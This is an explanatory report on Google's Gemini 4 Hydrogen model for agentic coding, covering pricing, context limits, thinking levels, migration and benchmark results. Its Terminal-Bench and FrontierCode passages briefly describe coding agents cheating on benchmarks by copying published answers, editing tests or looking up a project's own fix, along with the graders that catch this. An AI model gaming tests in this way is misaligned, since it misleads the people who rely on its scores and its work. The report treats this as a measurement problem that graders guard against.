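# Gemini 4 Hydrogen as a low-cost model for agentic coding

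## What Gemini 4 Hydrogen is and how it was released

Gemini 4 Hydrogen is a large language model that Google released on 12 November 2026. It is the cheapest Gemini 4 model, at $1.50 per million tokens read and $7.50 per million written (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). Google sells it chiefly for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a series of steps, using the result of each to choose the next. In the main announcement, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows". Google's accompanying post for programmers, *Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), describes its use more narrowly as "cost-efficient agentic coding and debugging".

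### An agent fixes a failing test

Suppose a program fails a test that checks whether it reads dates correctly, and the programmer asks an AI to find the cause and fix the code. A language model can't do this alone, because it only takes in and produces text. It needs a harness, which is separate software that opens files and runs commands for it. Google's Antigravity and Anthropic's Claude Code are both harnesses. A coding agent is a model that works through a harness in a loop, reading files, editing code, running commands and acting on the results.

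The harness first sends the model standing instructions, a description of each available tool and the programmer's request. The model responds with a call to run the test. The harness runs it, adds the error message to the end of the text and sends everything back. The model then calls for the file with the date code, and the harness adds that too. The model writes corrected lines, which the harness saves. After another call from the model, the harness reruns the test, and it passes. The sizes below are made up and exclude any tokens the model uses for reasoning, but the pattern is typical.

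| Call | What the model writes | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request to run the test | 5,000 | 100 |
| 2 | A request to see the date code | 6,000 | 100 |
| 3 | The corrected lines | 9,000 | 400 |
| 4 | A request to run the test again | 9,500 | 100 |
| 5 | A short account of the repair | 10,000 | 200 |

By the end, the exchange is 10,200 tokens long, but the model has read 39,500 tokens because it keeps no memory between calls. Each call must include everything the model should take into account, including its own earlier replies. Each call normally includes the tool descriptions as well. On 19 November, Google began previewing a search function that fetches a tool's description only when the model needs it. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a copy of Google's own notices, large tool sets then "no longer have to be sent in full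 on every request". Google can also store the exchange on its servers so that the programmer's software doesn't have to send it again, but the model still has to process the stored text.

Repetition adds up faster than one might expect. If the opening bundle has *s* tokens and each call adds *k* more, then *n* calls make the model read

$$ns + \frac{k\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With an opening bundle of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 more per call, a job of a hundred calls comes to 5.45 million tokens read, although the last and longest call contains only 104,000. The context window, which is the most tokens a model can hold at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes, limits the length of any single call. For Hydrogen that limit is about a million, so this job would fill roughly a tenth of it. The bill depends on the sum over all the calls, softened by the lower rate that providers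 charge for text they have recently processed. This is why a cheap model is attractive for agents in particular: a person who asks a chatbot one question pays for the text about once, and an agent can pay for the same file dozens of times.

The model and the harness are separate products. CodeMender, Google's command-line harness for finding and repairing security flaws, lets users choose the model with a short command option. Hydrogen became available there in preview on 19 November. CodeMender applies its own rules whichever model the user picks. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record that it caps how much of a file the model can read in one turn at 256 KiB, stops a command after 120 seconds by default, and limits the exploratory steps in a verification session to prevent endless loops. Such rules affect whether a repair succeeds, so Hydrogen's coding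 score in one harness could be higher or lower in another.

### The Gemini 4 family

Google named the Gemini 4 models after chemical elements, but the names don't show how the models rank. Hydrogen is the lightest element and the cheapest model, but the top model is Carbon, even though carbon is lighter than neon and argon. The table gives the date Google Cloud listed each model as generally available, meaning ready for production use and open to ordinary customers.

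| Model | Generally available | Purpose, according to Google | Subscribers with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | 13 October 2026 | Deep work on complex tasks, with quicker and shorter answers than Carbon | A $100-a-month plan, at launch |
| Carbon | 10 November 2026 | The hardest long projects and deep research | Google AI Ultra |
| Hydrogen | 12 November 2026 | Speed and efficiency in everyday coding and agent work | Everyone, including free users |
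| Neon | 18 November 2026 | Deep reasoning in software engineering, office work and science | Google AI Pro and Ultra |

In late October, two weeks before Carbon's general release, Google announced it for "a subset of cyber defenders", according to Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog closely follows new language models. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026), posted at 16:00 UTC on 10 November, announced its release to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Google released Hydrogen fifty hours later.

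For six days, the family had two large models and one small one. The two large models cost the same and were hard to tell apart from Google's descriptions, since Google Cloud recommends both for complex real-world tasks in coding, finance, law, cybersecurity and science. Google did say that Argon answers faster and uses fewer tokens per turn, a role Neon has since taken over. Google's comparison chart of 18 November, which Willison reproduced, includes Carbon, Neon and Hydrogen but not Argon, and on 1 December Google announced Argon's withdrawal. From 15 December, it will send requests for Argon to Carbon, and it recommends Neon to developers who want faster responses and lower token use.

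Hydrogen is meant to carry out work that a stronger model may have planned. In a passage that Willison quotes, Google assigned system design and subtle bugs to Carbon and Argon, and described Hydrogen as "a fast, disciplined execution model for writing code, running tests, and verifying changes". The date-parser repair above consists of those activities, apart from the first diagnosis. Google also said that Hydrogen can be used alone for everyday work, and it launched Orchestrator, an Antigravity option that passes a task back and forth between Hydrogen and a stronger model. The two uses are rather different, because a programmer who uses Hydrogen alone relies on it for every decision, including what is wrong, whereas in the paired arrangement the harder decisions can go to Carbon.

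### The model it succeeds

Hydrogen's predecessor is Gemini 3.8 Flash. "Flash" was Google's label for its faster, cheaper models. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026, 3.6 Flash on 21 July, 3.7 Flash on 13 August and 3.8 Flash on 2 September, according to its release notes for the Gemini API, which other companies' software uses to call the models (Google, 2026). Hydrogen followed 71 days after 3.8 Flash, without the Flash name.

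Hydrogen and 3.8 Flash overlap in purpose, but Google pitched 3.8 Flash for more demanding work. It introduced that model for "long-horizon software engineering", autonomous agents and complex business processes. Google now positions Carbon for long-horizon projects and recommends Hydrogen for everyday coding. The change has more to do with Google now selling models above Hydrogen than with any loss of ability.

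Google's documentation gives developers guidance on moving from 3.8 Flash to Hydrogen, which suggests that Hydrogen is its successor. In the trade press, *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen for everyday coding tasks* (Rojas, 2026) also described Hydrogen as the replacement for 3.8 Flash. But Google has not retired the older model, so businesses that built their software on it have no immediate need to move. 3.8 Flash remains the default in CodeMender, and on 20 November, eight days after Hydrogen's launch, Google Cloud began letting customers train their own versions of it. Since 1 December, Google has also been redirecting requests for the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.8 Flash.

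### Who can use it

Hydrogen is the most widely available Gemini 4 model, and the only one in Google's November chart that developers can use for free. They can access it through the Gemini API or Google AI Studio, a website for trying the models and building with them. Both services have a free tier and a paid tier, and Hydrogen is available on either tier. Carbon and Neon are available only on the paid tier.

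Most people who use Hydrogen probably won't have chosen it. It powers AI features in Google Search, as Willison pointed out, and it is in the Gemini app, where free users get it through automatic model selection, according to AlternativeTo's *Google launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen with 1M-token context and Antigravity Orchestrator* (2026). Businesses can use it in Google's Gemini service for companies and, with an eligible subscription, in Google Sheets. Google Cloud customers can call it through a global endpoint or keep processing within the United States or the European Union.

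Access is narrower in Antigravity, the product for which the coding claims matter most. Google offers Hydrogen there to subscribers of its AI Pro and AI Ultra plans, so a programmer with a free account can call the model from their own software but cannot select it in Google's coding tool. Developers who would rather not run a harness themselves can use Google's Managed Agents service, which opened in preview in May. It runs the whole agent loop on Google's machines, in an isolated Linux environment where the agent can write and execute code. On 12 November Google announced in its API notices that Hydrogen was the new default model for the Antigravity agent in that service, so developers who had never picked a model there would have been switched to it.

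### The release on 12 November

Google's general announcement and its post for programmers are both time-stamped 18:00 UTC. They seem to have been scheduled, since the time falls exactly on the hour, as it does for Carbon's post two days earlier. Google Cloud and the Gemini API team posted their own entries the same day, without giving a time.

Both entries list Hydrogen as generally available from that day, and Rojas reported that developers could start building with it in AI Studio immediately. Google's API notices gave Hydrogen's rates without an end date. Two days earlier, Google had launched Carbon's pricing with a 50% discount until the end of the month, but it offered no such discount on Hydrogen.

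## Context window, accepted inputs and thinking levels

Hydrogen's context window is 1,048,576 tokens. Google Cloud counts everything in a call against that limit: the instructions and files the model reads, its reasoning, its tool calls and its final answer. A developer who sends 900,000 tokens therefore leaves fewer than 150,000 for everything the model generates.

Google Cloud's comparison of ten Gemini models lists the same context window for Hydrogen as for the others, including the older and smaller 3.5 Flash-Lite. The output limit rose with Gemini 4. Gemini 3.8 Flash can write at most 65,536 tokens in one response, while Google Cloud lists the full 1,048,576 for all four Gemini 4 models. *Gemini 4 Hydrogen vs Claude Opus 5.5*, a comparison by a cloud engineer (Aleinikov, 2026), reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which costs more than Hydrogen, has a window of about the same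 size but a limit of 128,000 output tokens.

### Answers longer than 65,536 tokens

Hydrogen still writes in segments of up to 65,536 tokens, and by default a request ends after one. Filling the whole context window would take sixteen segments, but the prompt always uses some of the space. To get a longer answer, a developer raises the request's `max_output_tokens` setting above 65,536, and Google's software library then requests the further segments automatically. Developers who have written their own loop can request the next segment themselves by sending back a "continuation token", which identifies the unfinished answer. Google calls this mode "long decode".

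Ordinary web requests are poorly suited to such long answers because the connection typically closes after 60 seconds. Google's *Background execution* describes a solution in the Interactions API, the newer of Google's two interfaces for calling Gemini. If the developer sets `background` to true, the API immediately returns an ID and the job continues on Google's servers. The developer's program can check every few seconds whether the job has finished. It can also receive the text as the model writes it and, if the connection drops, resume from the last piece that arrived. Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026), which summarizes Google's guide to the model, presents background execution as the way to get a million-token output.

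Coding agents rarely need to write that much at once. The longest reply in the date-parser repair was 400 tokens, while one segment can hold about 6,500 lines of code at ten tokens a line. The extra space may be more useful for reasoning, since thinking tokens (those a model spends on reasoning, which Google bills as output) count toward the same limit.

In September, Google clarified that `max_output_tokens` is a hard cutoff on thinking and visible text combined, according to *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation. If a developer sets it low to save money and the model reaches the cutoff while it is still reasoning, the developer pays for the thinking tokens and may get no answer.

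### What Hydrogen can read and write

Hydrogen accepts text, images, video, audio and PDFs, and Google lists text as its only output. It also reads Microsoft Office and OpenDocument files, according to *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Reaches Firebase AI Logic and Rejects Old Settings* (2026), from the developer news site Firerun. A programmer can give it a screen recording of a bug or a client's Word specification. A harness can also return an image or PDF as the result of a tool call, so an agent could edit a web page, take a screenshot and check the layout in its next call.

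Images, videos, audio and documents also take up space in the context window. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) introduced the `media_resolution` setting, which controls how many tokens an image, video or document uses. Finer detail uses more tokens. Audio uses a fixed number of tokens per second, whatever the setting.

Hydrogen can't generate images or audio, and it doesn't work with the Live API, Google's service for real-time spoken conversation. An agent building a website with Hydrogen can write the pages but needs another model to create images for them or read them aloud.

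The harness may accept fewer kinds of input than the model. Tech Dev Notes reported that Google's managed Antigravity agent accepted only text and images when Google documented it in September. The agent ran on an earlier model then, and Google may have added more input types since Hydrogen became its default.

### Whether a code repository fits

The number of tokens in a line of code varies with the language and the programmer's style. Ten is a rough working figure, and it gives

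$$60{,}000 \text{ lines} \times 10 = 600{,}000 \text{ tokens}$$

for a mid-sized repository of 60,000 lines. That fits, with about 449,000 tokens to spare. A repository of 100,000 lines comes to a million tokens and also fits, but only just. It leaves 48,576 tokens for the instructions, the reasoning and the answer together, which is less than one full output segment. At twelve tokens a line, the larger repository wouldn't fit at all.

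Loading a whole repository is usually a poor idea for an agent, even when it fits in the context window. Including the 60,000-line repository in every call would have increased the five-call repair from 39,500 input tokens to more than 3 million. Aleinikov notes that the price per token is the same however full the window is.

Accuracy is another reason to send less. The window limit determines only what the API will accept, and language models tend to become less reliable as their input grows, particularly when the relevant passage is surrounded by similar ones. This is common in code, where a repository might contain three functions that parse dates, only one of which the program still uses. An agent's history can also include both the old and the corrected version of a file. Developers can test for this on their own code by asking the model about a known bug twice, once with only the relevant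 files and once with the whole repository.

The September documentation for Google's managed Antigravity agent listed a context window of 1,048,576 tokens and a compaction threshold of about 135,000, roughly an eighth of the window, according to Tech Dev Notes. Compaction replaces the earlier part of the exchange with a shorter version, usually a summary. Cost, speed and accuracy are all plausible reasons for doing it so early. The hundred-call job described earlier, which peaks at 104,000 tokens, would finish without compaction, but a longer job growing at the same rate would reach the threshold at about call 131. The agent might then have to reopen files it had already read because the summary left out a detail it needed. If Google has kept the threshold for Hydrogen, the managed agent's usable context is closer to 135,000 tokens than to a million.

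### The four thinking levels

Hydrogen reasons in text before it answers, and the thinking level controls how much. Google Cloud's *Thinking*, a guide written before Hydrogen's release, includes samples of this kind of reasoning from other Gemini models. When asked to solve *x*² + 4*x* + 4 = 0, Gemini 3.1 Pro factored the equation and found the answer, then checked it with the quadratic formula, by completing the square and by substituting the answer back in. In another sample, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved the same equation, and its reasoning was longer than its answer, taking up 886 of the 1,525 tokens in the exchange.

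Google Cloud defines Hydrogen's four levels by the amount of reasoning and the kind of work they suit:

| Level | Amount of reasoning | Suggested work |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Fewer thinking tokens, for faster replies | Simple tasks in large numbers |
| Medium | A balance between quality and speed | Moderately complex tasks with some intermediate steps |
| High (default) | A large allowance | Complex problems, code verification, many rounds of tool use |
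| Xhigh | The maximum | The hardest mathematics and science, formal verification, long software projects |

A coding agent works through many rounds of tool use, so most agent work falls at the high thinking level or above under Google's definitions. Xhigh is new and also available on Neon, but Google Cloud's migration guide doesn't list it for Carbon or Argon. Google has removed "minimal", a level below low that 3.6 Flash offered.

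The developer sets the level in the request. In Python, a call at medium looks like this:

```python
thinking = types.ThinkingConfig(thinking_level="MEDIUM")

response = client.models.generate_content(
    model="gemini-4-hydrogen",
    contents="Why does the date test fail?",
    config=types.GenerateContentConfig(thinking_config=thinking),
)
```

The thinking level is set for each request, so a harness could use low for a routine edit and high for a diagnosis. The level doesn't fix the number of tokens used. Basu Mallick and Schmid described the levels in Gemini 3 as relative guidelines, not strict token guarantees, so a hard question can use far more tokens than an easy one at the same level. The API returns the number of thinking tokens with each response, which lets a developer check how many a particular task used.

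The thinking level can also affect how many tool calls an agent makes. Google Cloud advises developers whose Gemini 3 agents make too many calls to lower the level or tell the model that its calls are limited. If Hydrogen responds in the same way, a lower level would reduce the cost of input tokens as well as reasoning tokens.

It is less clear how far a programmer can safely lower the thinking level. Aleinikov warns that low and medium noticeably weaken Hydrogen's reasoning across several files, but this is one engineer's judgment, and the effect probably depends on the code. Google's migration guide, quoted by Firerun, recommends that teams test both medium and high on their own tasks.

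### Moving from Gemini 3.8 Flash

To run on Hydrogen, a program built for 3.8 Flash needs the new model name and a current version of Google's software library. It may also contain settings that Hydrogen treats differently. The table combines Google Cloud's checklist with Firerun's account of the release notes for Firebase AI Logic, a Google service that mobile and web apps use to call Gemini.

| In the existing program | With Hydrogen | What to do |
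|---|---|---|
| No thinking level | The model uses high; 3.8 Flash used medium | Choose a level explicitly |
| A numerical limit on thinking tokens (`thinking_budget`) | The API rejects the request | Set a thinking level |
| Controls on the randomness of the wording (`temperature`, `top_p`, `top_k`) | The API ignores them | Remove them |
| Penalties for repeated words, or a request for several alternative answers | The API rejects the request | Remove them |
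| Explicit caching, in which the developer picks out text for Google to store and reuse | Not available | Put unchanging text at the start of the prompt |

The rejected requests are easier to catch than the new default thinking level, because they fail the first time anyone tests the program, while the new default causes no error. As Firerun points out, a program that never set a level moves from medium to high without any change to its code, and the developer may notice only slower replies and a larger bill.

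The caching change matters to agents because their calls all start with the same text. Google now detects repeated text automatically and bills it at a reduced rate if it comes at the start of the prompt and is long enough. Google Cloud lists the minimum as 4,096 tokens. Firebase's notes list the same minimum for the Gemini API but 6,144 for calls through Google Cloud, so developers using Google Cloud would be safer assuming 6,144. A harness that puts the date or the user's latest request before its standing instructions could lose the discount.

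Developers who wrote their own agent loop need to check that it sends Gemini's "thought signatures" back with the rest of the history. A thought signature is a piece of data attached to the model's replies that lets it resume its earlier reasoning, which it would lose if the program sent back only the visible text. The API returns an error if a required signature is missing. For Hydrogen, Google Cloud tells developers to keep the signatures from all previous turns, including those on final answers. When the model requests several tools at once, only the first request should carry a signature. A ready-made harness should handle all of this.

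Businesses that have trained their own version of 3.8 Flash cannot transfer that training to a newer Gemini model, and Google Cloud recommends testing the new model without customization first. Firebase AI Logic did not yet support xhigh or long decode when Firerun reported on it in mid-November, so apps that called Hydrogen through it had three thinking levels and a 65,536-token output limit.

Hydrogen may not be a long-term replacement for 3.8 Flash either. As of 18 November, Google Cloud listed it as a "short-term availability" model, with no retirement date announced. This is awkward for mobile apps, because users can take months to install an update, and old versions would keep requesting the model after Google withdrew it. Firebase advises developers to store the model's name in a setting they can change remotely.

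## Coding ability and speed: what was measured and by whom

There is still little independent evidence of how well Hydrogen codes. The firmest result comes from the Intelligence Index, a general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which coding makes up only a quarter. Aleinikov reports that Hydrogen scored 51 at the default high thinking level and 54 at xhigh. The higher score is four points below Claude Opus 5.5's. Artificial Analysis also runs a separate index for coding agents, but searches found no score for Hydrogen on it.

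| Test | Hydrogen | Compared with | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, high | 51 | Argon, 50 | Artificial Analysis (independent) |
| Intelligence Index, xhigh | 54 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Artificial Analysis (independent) |
| OSWorld | 77.6% | Claude Opus 5.5, 87.2% | Probably each model's maker |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 57% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 18.2% | Unclear; figures unconfirmed |
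| Coding Agent Index | None found | Gemini 4 Carbon, 55 | Artificial Analysis (independent) |

The Terminal-Bench figures would be the most direct evidence of coding ability, but they are also the least certain, because they remain unconfirmed and it is unclear whether Google or someone else ran the test.

### What the coding tests ask

Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks at a computer's command line. According to the research group Epoch AI, each task consists of an instruction, an isolated computing environment and a test script. The agent has to find out what is on the machine, plan the steps itself and run the commands. The script then checks the outcome, and the attempt either passes or fails, so an agent that repairs four of five faults gets no credit.

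Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* lists 66 tasks in software, machine learning, science, operations, security, hardware and media. A model can therefore lose points for weaknesses that would not matter to a web developer.

Version 4.1 keeps the same tasks but changes how solutions are checked. According to Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, the new scripts accept some valid solutions that the old ones rejected and run the agent's code in a separate process so that it can't interfere with the grading. Cheating is a problem because the tasks and their solutions are public, so Artificial Analysis has an AI judge read the full log of every passing attempt. An attempt scores zero if the agent copied a published answer or edited the tests.

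The firm runs each task three times and averages the results. With 66 tasks, each one accounts for about 1.5 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between models means little. The gap between 57% and 18.2% is about 26 tasks, which is far too large to be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDK vs. Opencode* gives 3.8 Flash 15% on version 4.0, which makes the 18.2% plausible, but no similar result supports the 57%.

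FrontierCode, from the coding-agent company Cognition, is closer to ordinary professional programming. The agent receives a real open-source project and must make a change that the project's maintainer would accept. An attempt scores zero if it fails any blocking check, and otherwise scores 70% to 100%, depending on how many lesser requirements it meets. In the date-parser repair, a patch that fixed the failing test but broke another function would presumably score zero, while a correct but clumsy patch might get 80%.

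This scale makes the average harder to interpret. If an agent averages 50%, it could have passed every blocking check in anywhere from 50% to 71% (0.5 ÷ 0.7) of its attempts. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so models are less likely to have been trained on them than on Terminal-Bench's. Agents may use the internet, but an agent scores zero if it looks up the project's own fix.

The Coding Agent Index adds a third test, SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, which has 124 questions about how existing code behaves. An AI judge marks the answers against 1,306 criteria, about ten per question, and a single miss fails the whole answer. The index is the plain average of the three tests. For 3.8 Flash, which scored 41% on FrontierCode, 15% on Terminal-Bench and 44% on the code questions, Artificial Analysis arrived at

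$$\frac{41 + 15 + 44}{3} \approx 33.$$

Hydrogen's predecessor was much weaker at long terminal jobs than at changing or explaining code. If the 57% figure is right, Google has fixed most of that weakness. The missing index result would matter more to many programmers, because it would include FrontierCode, the test closest to the everyday coding that Google recommends Hydrogen for.

### How the harness affects a score

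A coding-agent score measures a model together with its harness, the agent software that runs it. Artificial Analysis lists every result by model and harness, with different thinking levels on separate rows. Epoch AI also reports Terminal-Bench results this way because the choice of harness can change the score.

Under CodeMender's default limit of 120 seconds per command, for instance, a model would never get the result of a five-minute test suite, however good its code was. A slow harness can also use up the time allowed for a task, and Artificial Analysis scores attempts that time out as zero.

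To isolate the harness's effect, testers have to keep the model fixed and change the harness. Artificial Analysis did this with an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, which it ran in Claude Code, Cursor and Opencode. Most comparisons between companies change both the model and the harness. Google's models usually run in Antigravity and Anthropic's in Claude Code, so a lead of one or two points might come from either the model or the harness.

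Companies' own tests can be even harder to reproduce. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, released in May, Google ran the SWE-Bench Pro coding test in an internal version of Antigravity. If Google tested Hydrogen the same way, customers using the public version or another harness could get different results.

### General ability and computer use

The Intelligence Index covers much more than programming. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* sets out the current version, v5, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted groups:

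| Group (25% each) | Tests and their share of the index | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% | Changes real projects and completes command-line jobs |
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Produces office documents, automates business software and answers questions on long PDFs |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% | Carries out research computing and solves hard physics problems |
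| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Answers factual and expert-level questions |

Hydrogen's three-point gain from high to xhigh could come from a 12-point improvement on each coding test with everything else unchanged, or equally from better physics results with no improvement in coding. A programmer therefore can't use the total to decide whether to pay for the extra reasoning. The one-point lead over Argon is too small to rank the two models, especially since Artificial Analysis runs four of the nine tests only once per question or task.

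OSWorld tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen. The model receives a screenshot, chooses where to click or what to type, and repeats this with each new screenshot. When it finishes, a script checks whether the files and settings match what the task required. The test is relevant to a coding agent that has to click through a web page to check that its change worked, but much less so to one that only edits files and runs tests.

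According to Aleinikov's figures, Hydrogen fails 22.4% of OSWorld tasks, about 1.75 times the 12.8% that Opus 5.5 fails. Google and Anthropic probably each supplied their own model's score. OSWorld is not on Artificial Analysis' list of evaluations, and Google ran the test itself for Gemini 3.5 Flash, averaging five runs and allowing up to 100 steps per task. Differences in tools or step limits between the two companies' tests could account for some of the gap.

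### Scores from different versions

Test versions have changed so often in 2026 that two scores a month apart may not be comparable. The clearest example for Hydrogen is Argon, which scored 53 on the Intelligence Index when Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) appeared on 30 September, but only 50 by the time of Hydrogen's release. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse, because the 53 belongs to v4.3.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*, and v5 has since replaced it. The older version had ten tests, including a scientific programming test that v5 dropped in favor of FrontierCode. Comparing Hydrogen's 51 with Argon's 53 would therefore wrongly put Argon ahead, when on the same version Hydrogen is level or slightly better.

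Artificial Analysis (2026) had good reasons for the changes in v4.2, which it announced in early September. It removed a science test because models were scoring close to the maximum, and it gave more weight to private questions so that companies couldn't tune their models to the test.

Changes to the Coding Agent Index have had larger effects. Artificial Analysis' *Antigravity SDK vs. Cursor CLI* gives 3.8 Flash a score of 59 on v1.4 of the index. The model scored 33 on v2.0 with the same thinking level and harness. Its Terminal-Bench result fell from 81% on version 2.1 to 15% on version 4.0, which has harder tasks. Over the same period, the firm twice revised how it graded the code questions, and the model's score on them rose from 35% to 44%.

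The coding index scores for Carbon and Opus 5.5 also changed in the weeks around Hydrogen's release. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) listed Carbon at 59 and Opus 5.5 at 62. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) listed them at 55 and 58.

| Model | Index | Earlier score | Later score |
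|---|---|---|---|
| Argon (high) | Intelligence | 53, September | 50, mid-November |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (high) | Coding Agent | 59 on v1.4 | 33 on v2.0 |
| Carbon (high) | Coding Agent | 59, October | 55, November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | Coding Agent | 62, October | 58, November |

Both models lost four points and stayed three apart, which suggests that the test became harder. Version 2.1 came out in November with a new edition of FrontierCode and the revised Terminal-Bench scripts. Neon scored 59 that month, the same as Carbon in October, but Artificial Analysis puts Neon about three points ahead when it compares them directly.

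Argon's scores allow a rough comparison across versions of the Intelligence Index. In September, 3.8 Flash was 12 points behind Argon, and in November Hydrogen at high was one point ahead of it. That implies Hydrogen improved on 3.8 Flash by around 13 points, whereas subtracting the published scores (51 minus 41) gives ten. Neither number is exact, because a new version doesn't lower every model's score equally, but both suggest a substantial gain in general ability.

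### Distance from the leading models

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the Intelligence Index on 18 November, and Neon came third. The top two are still among the strongest public models in early December. The table combines Artificial Analysis' November Intelligence Index scores with those Aleinikov reported for Hydrogen and Opus 5.5.

| Model | Intelligence Index | Coding Agent Index |
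|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | First place | 58 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Second place | Not given |
| Gemini 4 Neon (xhigh) | 61 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 60 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 58 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (xhigh) | 54 | None found |

The columns measure different things on different scales, so Hydrogen's 54 in the first can't be meaningfully compared with Carbon's 55 in the second. In the first column, Hydrogen is six points behind Carbon and seven behind Neon. These are clear gaps, but smaller than the about 13 points that seem to separate Hydrogen from its predecessor.

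On Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late November, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67.2%, followed by Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%, according to Artificial Analysis. Only about two tasks separate first place from third. Hydrogen's unconfirmed 57% on version 4.1 is about ten points below the leader, which would be a strong result for the cheapest model in the Gemini 4 family. This comparison is approximate because the two versions use the same tasks but different checking scripts.

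### Is Hydrogen 2.5 times faster?

In the trade press, the headline *Google Launches Gemini 4 Hydrogen With 2.5x Faster Performance* (Ishtiaque, 2026) doesn't specify which model Hydrogen is compared with or what was measured. If it means that Hydrogen finishes tasks 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash, no independent measurement yet confirms it. *Google’s Gemini 4 Hydrogen Turns Model Choice Into a Routing Decision* (Smith, 2026) reports that Google also promises faster completion from Orchestrator, but that claim concerns Hydrogen working with a stronger model.

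"Faster" can refer to output speed, the number of tokens a model produces per second, or to time per task. A model with a high output speed can still take a long time over a job if it writes a great deal. For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* calculates time per task as

$$\text{time per task} = \frac{\text{output tokens per task}}{\text{output tokens per second}}.$$

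Neon generates tokens 1.9 times as fast as Carbon but finishes tasks only 1.7 times as fast. Artificial Analysis measured about 110 tokens per second for Neon at xhigh and 57 for Carbon at high. But Neon also uses about 15% more tokens per task, and it takes 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon.

By the same formula, Hydrogen could be 2.5 times as fast as 3.8 Flash by writing 2.5 times as many tokens per second, or by writing half as many tokens at 1.25 times the speed. Searches found no independent measurement of Hydrogen's output speed. On 13 November, the day after its release, Artificial Analysis ranked it third for shortest time per task, behind GPT-6 Luna at 0.6 minutes and GPT-6.1 Terra at 1.2 minutes. All three models were set to their low thinking level, but Hydrogen's default is high, so a programmer who keeps the default will probably wait longer.

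For coding agents, Artificial Analysis measures elapsed time instead of using this formula, so the result includes running commands and waiting for their output. The firm notes that a fast model can therefore be slow overall if it takes more steps or relies heavily on tools. In its comparison of two pairs of model and harness, Google's 3.8 Flash, in Antigravity's developer kit, took 202.5 turns and 13.1 minutes per task, or about 4 seconds a turn. The Chinese model GLM-5.3, in Opencode, took 111.5 turns and 56.2 minutes, or about 30 seconds a turn. Google's model finished sooner despite taking nearly twice as many turns, but it scored 16 points lower on the index.

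One way to test the claim is to check whether Hydrogen averages about 5.2 minutes on the same tasks in the same harness, compared with its predecessor's 13.1. Suppose that 3 of those 13.1 minutes were spent running commands. If Hydrogen ran the same commands, it would have only 2.2 minutes for work that took its predecessor 10.1, so the model would have to be about 4.5 times as fast. Reducing the number of turns would be an easier way to reach the target, because each turn avoided saves both the model's time and the command's.

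Thinking levels complicate the test because Hydrogen would reason more than 3.8 Flash at default settings, while running Hydrogen at low would favor it. A team could run its own test with both models at the same level on a few dozen past bugs, counting only the repairs that pass so that an agent that gives up early doesn't look fast.

### Early use by developers

Aleinikov gives the most detailed account so far of how Hydrogen feels in use. He writes that developers who tried it alongside Opus 5.5 found it fast enough to change their daily habits, and found its code quality "surprisingly close" to that of Opus 5.5. He recommends Hydrogen as the default for daily coding and Opus 5.5 for unclear architectural decisions and the hardest computer-use work.

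His division of labor fits the benchmark scores and resembles Google's advice to leave system design to larger models. But he published it less than three days after Hydrogen's release, too early to know how the code would hold up over months of maintenance. Speed is also easier to judge than quality, because a programmer notices a short wait at once but may not find a subtle bug for weeks.

Aleinikov's claim that Hydrogen closes more than 90% of the benchmark gap with Opus 5.5 is misleading. He apparently divided Hydrogen's score at xhigh, 54, by Opus 5.5's 58 to get 93%, but that is the ratio of the two scores. Measuring how much of the gap has closed requires a starting point, and 3.8 Flash is the natural choice. Hydrogen at high is an estimated 13 points ahead of 3.8 Flash, which would put 3.8 Flash at about 38 on the current index, 20 points below Opus 5.5. Hydrogen at xhigh has closed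 16 of those 20 points, or about 80%.

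## False statements, harmful actions and safety disclosures

The summary line of Kavukcuoglu's announcement describes Hydrogen as built for "reliable agentic workflows". There is little public evidence that Hydrogen is reliable. Google says that it fabricates less than a fifth as many claims as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but searches found no description of the test behind that figure, no independent hallucination rate for Hydrogen and no safety document about it.

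### How an agent's errors differ from a chatbot's

A chatbot's false statements usually cause harm when a person acts on them. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, cites a public tracker that by June had found 1,598 US court cases involving citations invented by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on lawyers who had submitted eight made-up quotations and 15 nonexistent cases, which they could have looked up before filing.

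A coding agent's harness runs a command as soon as the model writes it, unless a setting requires the programmer's approval. If the command deletes the wrong folder, the files are gone before anyone has read the agent's explanation.

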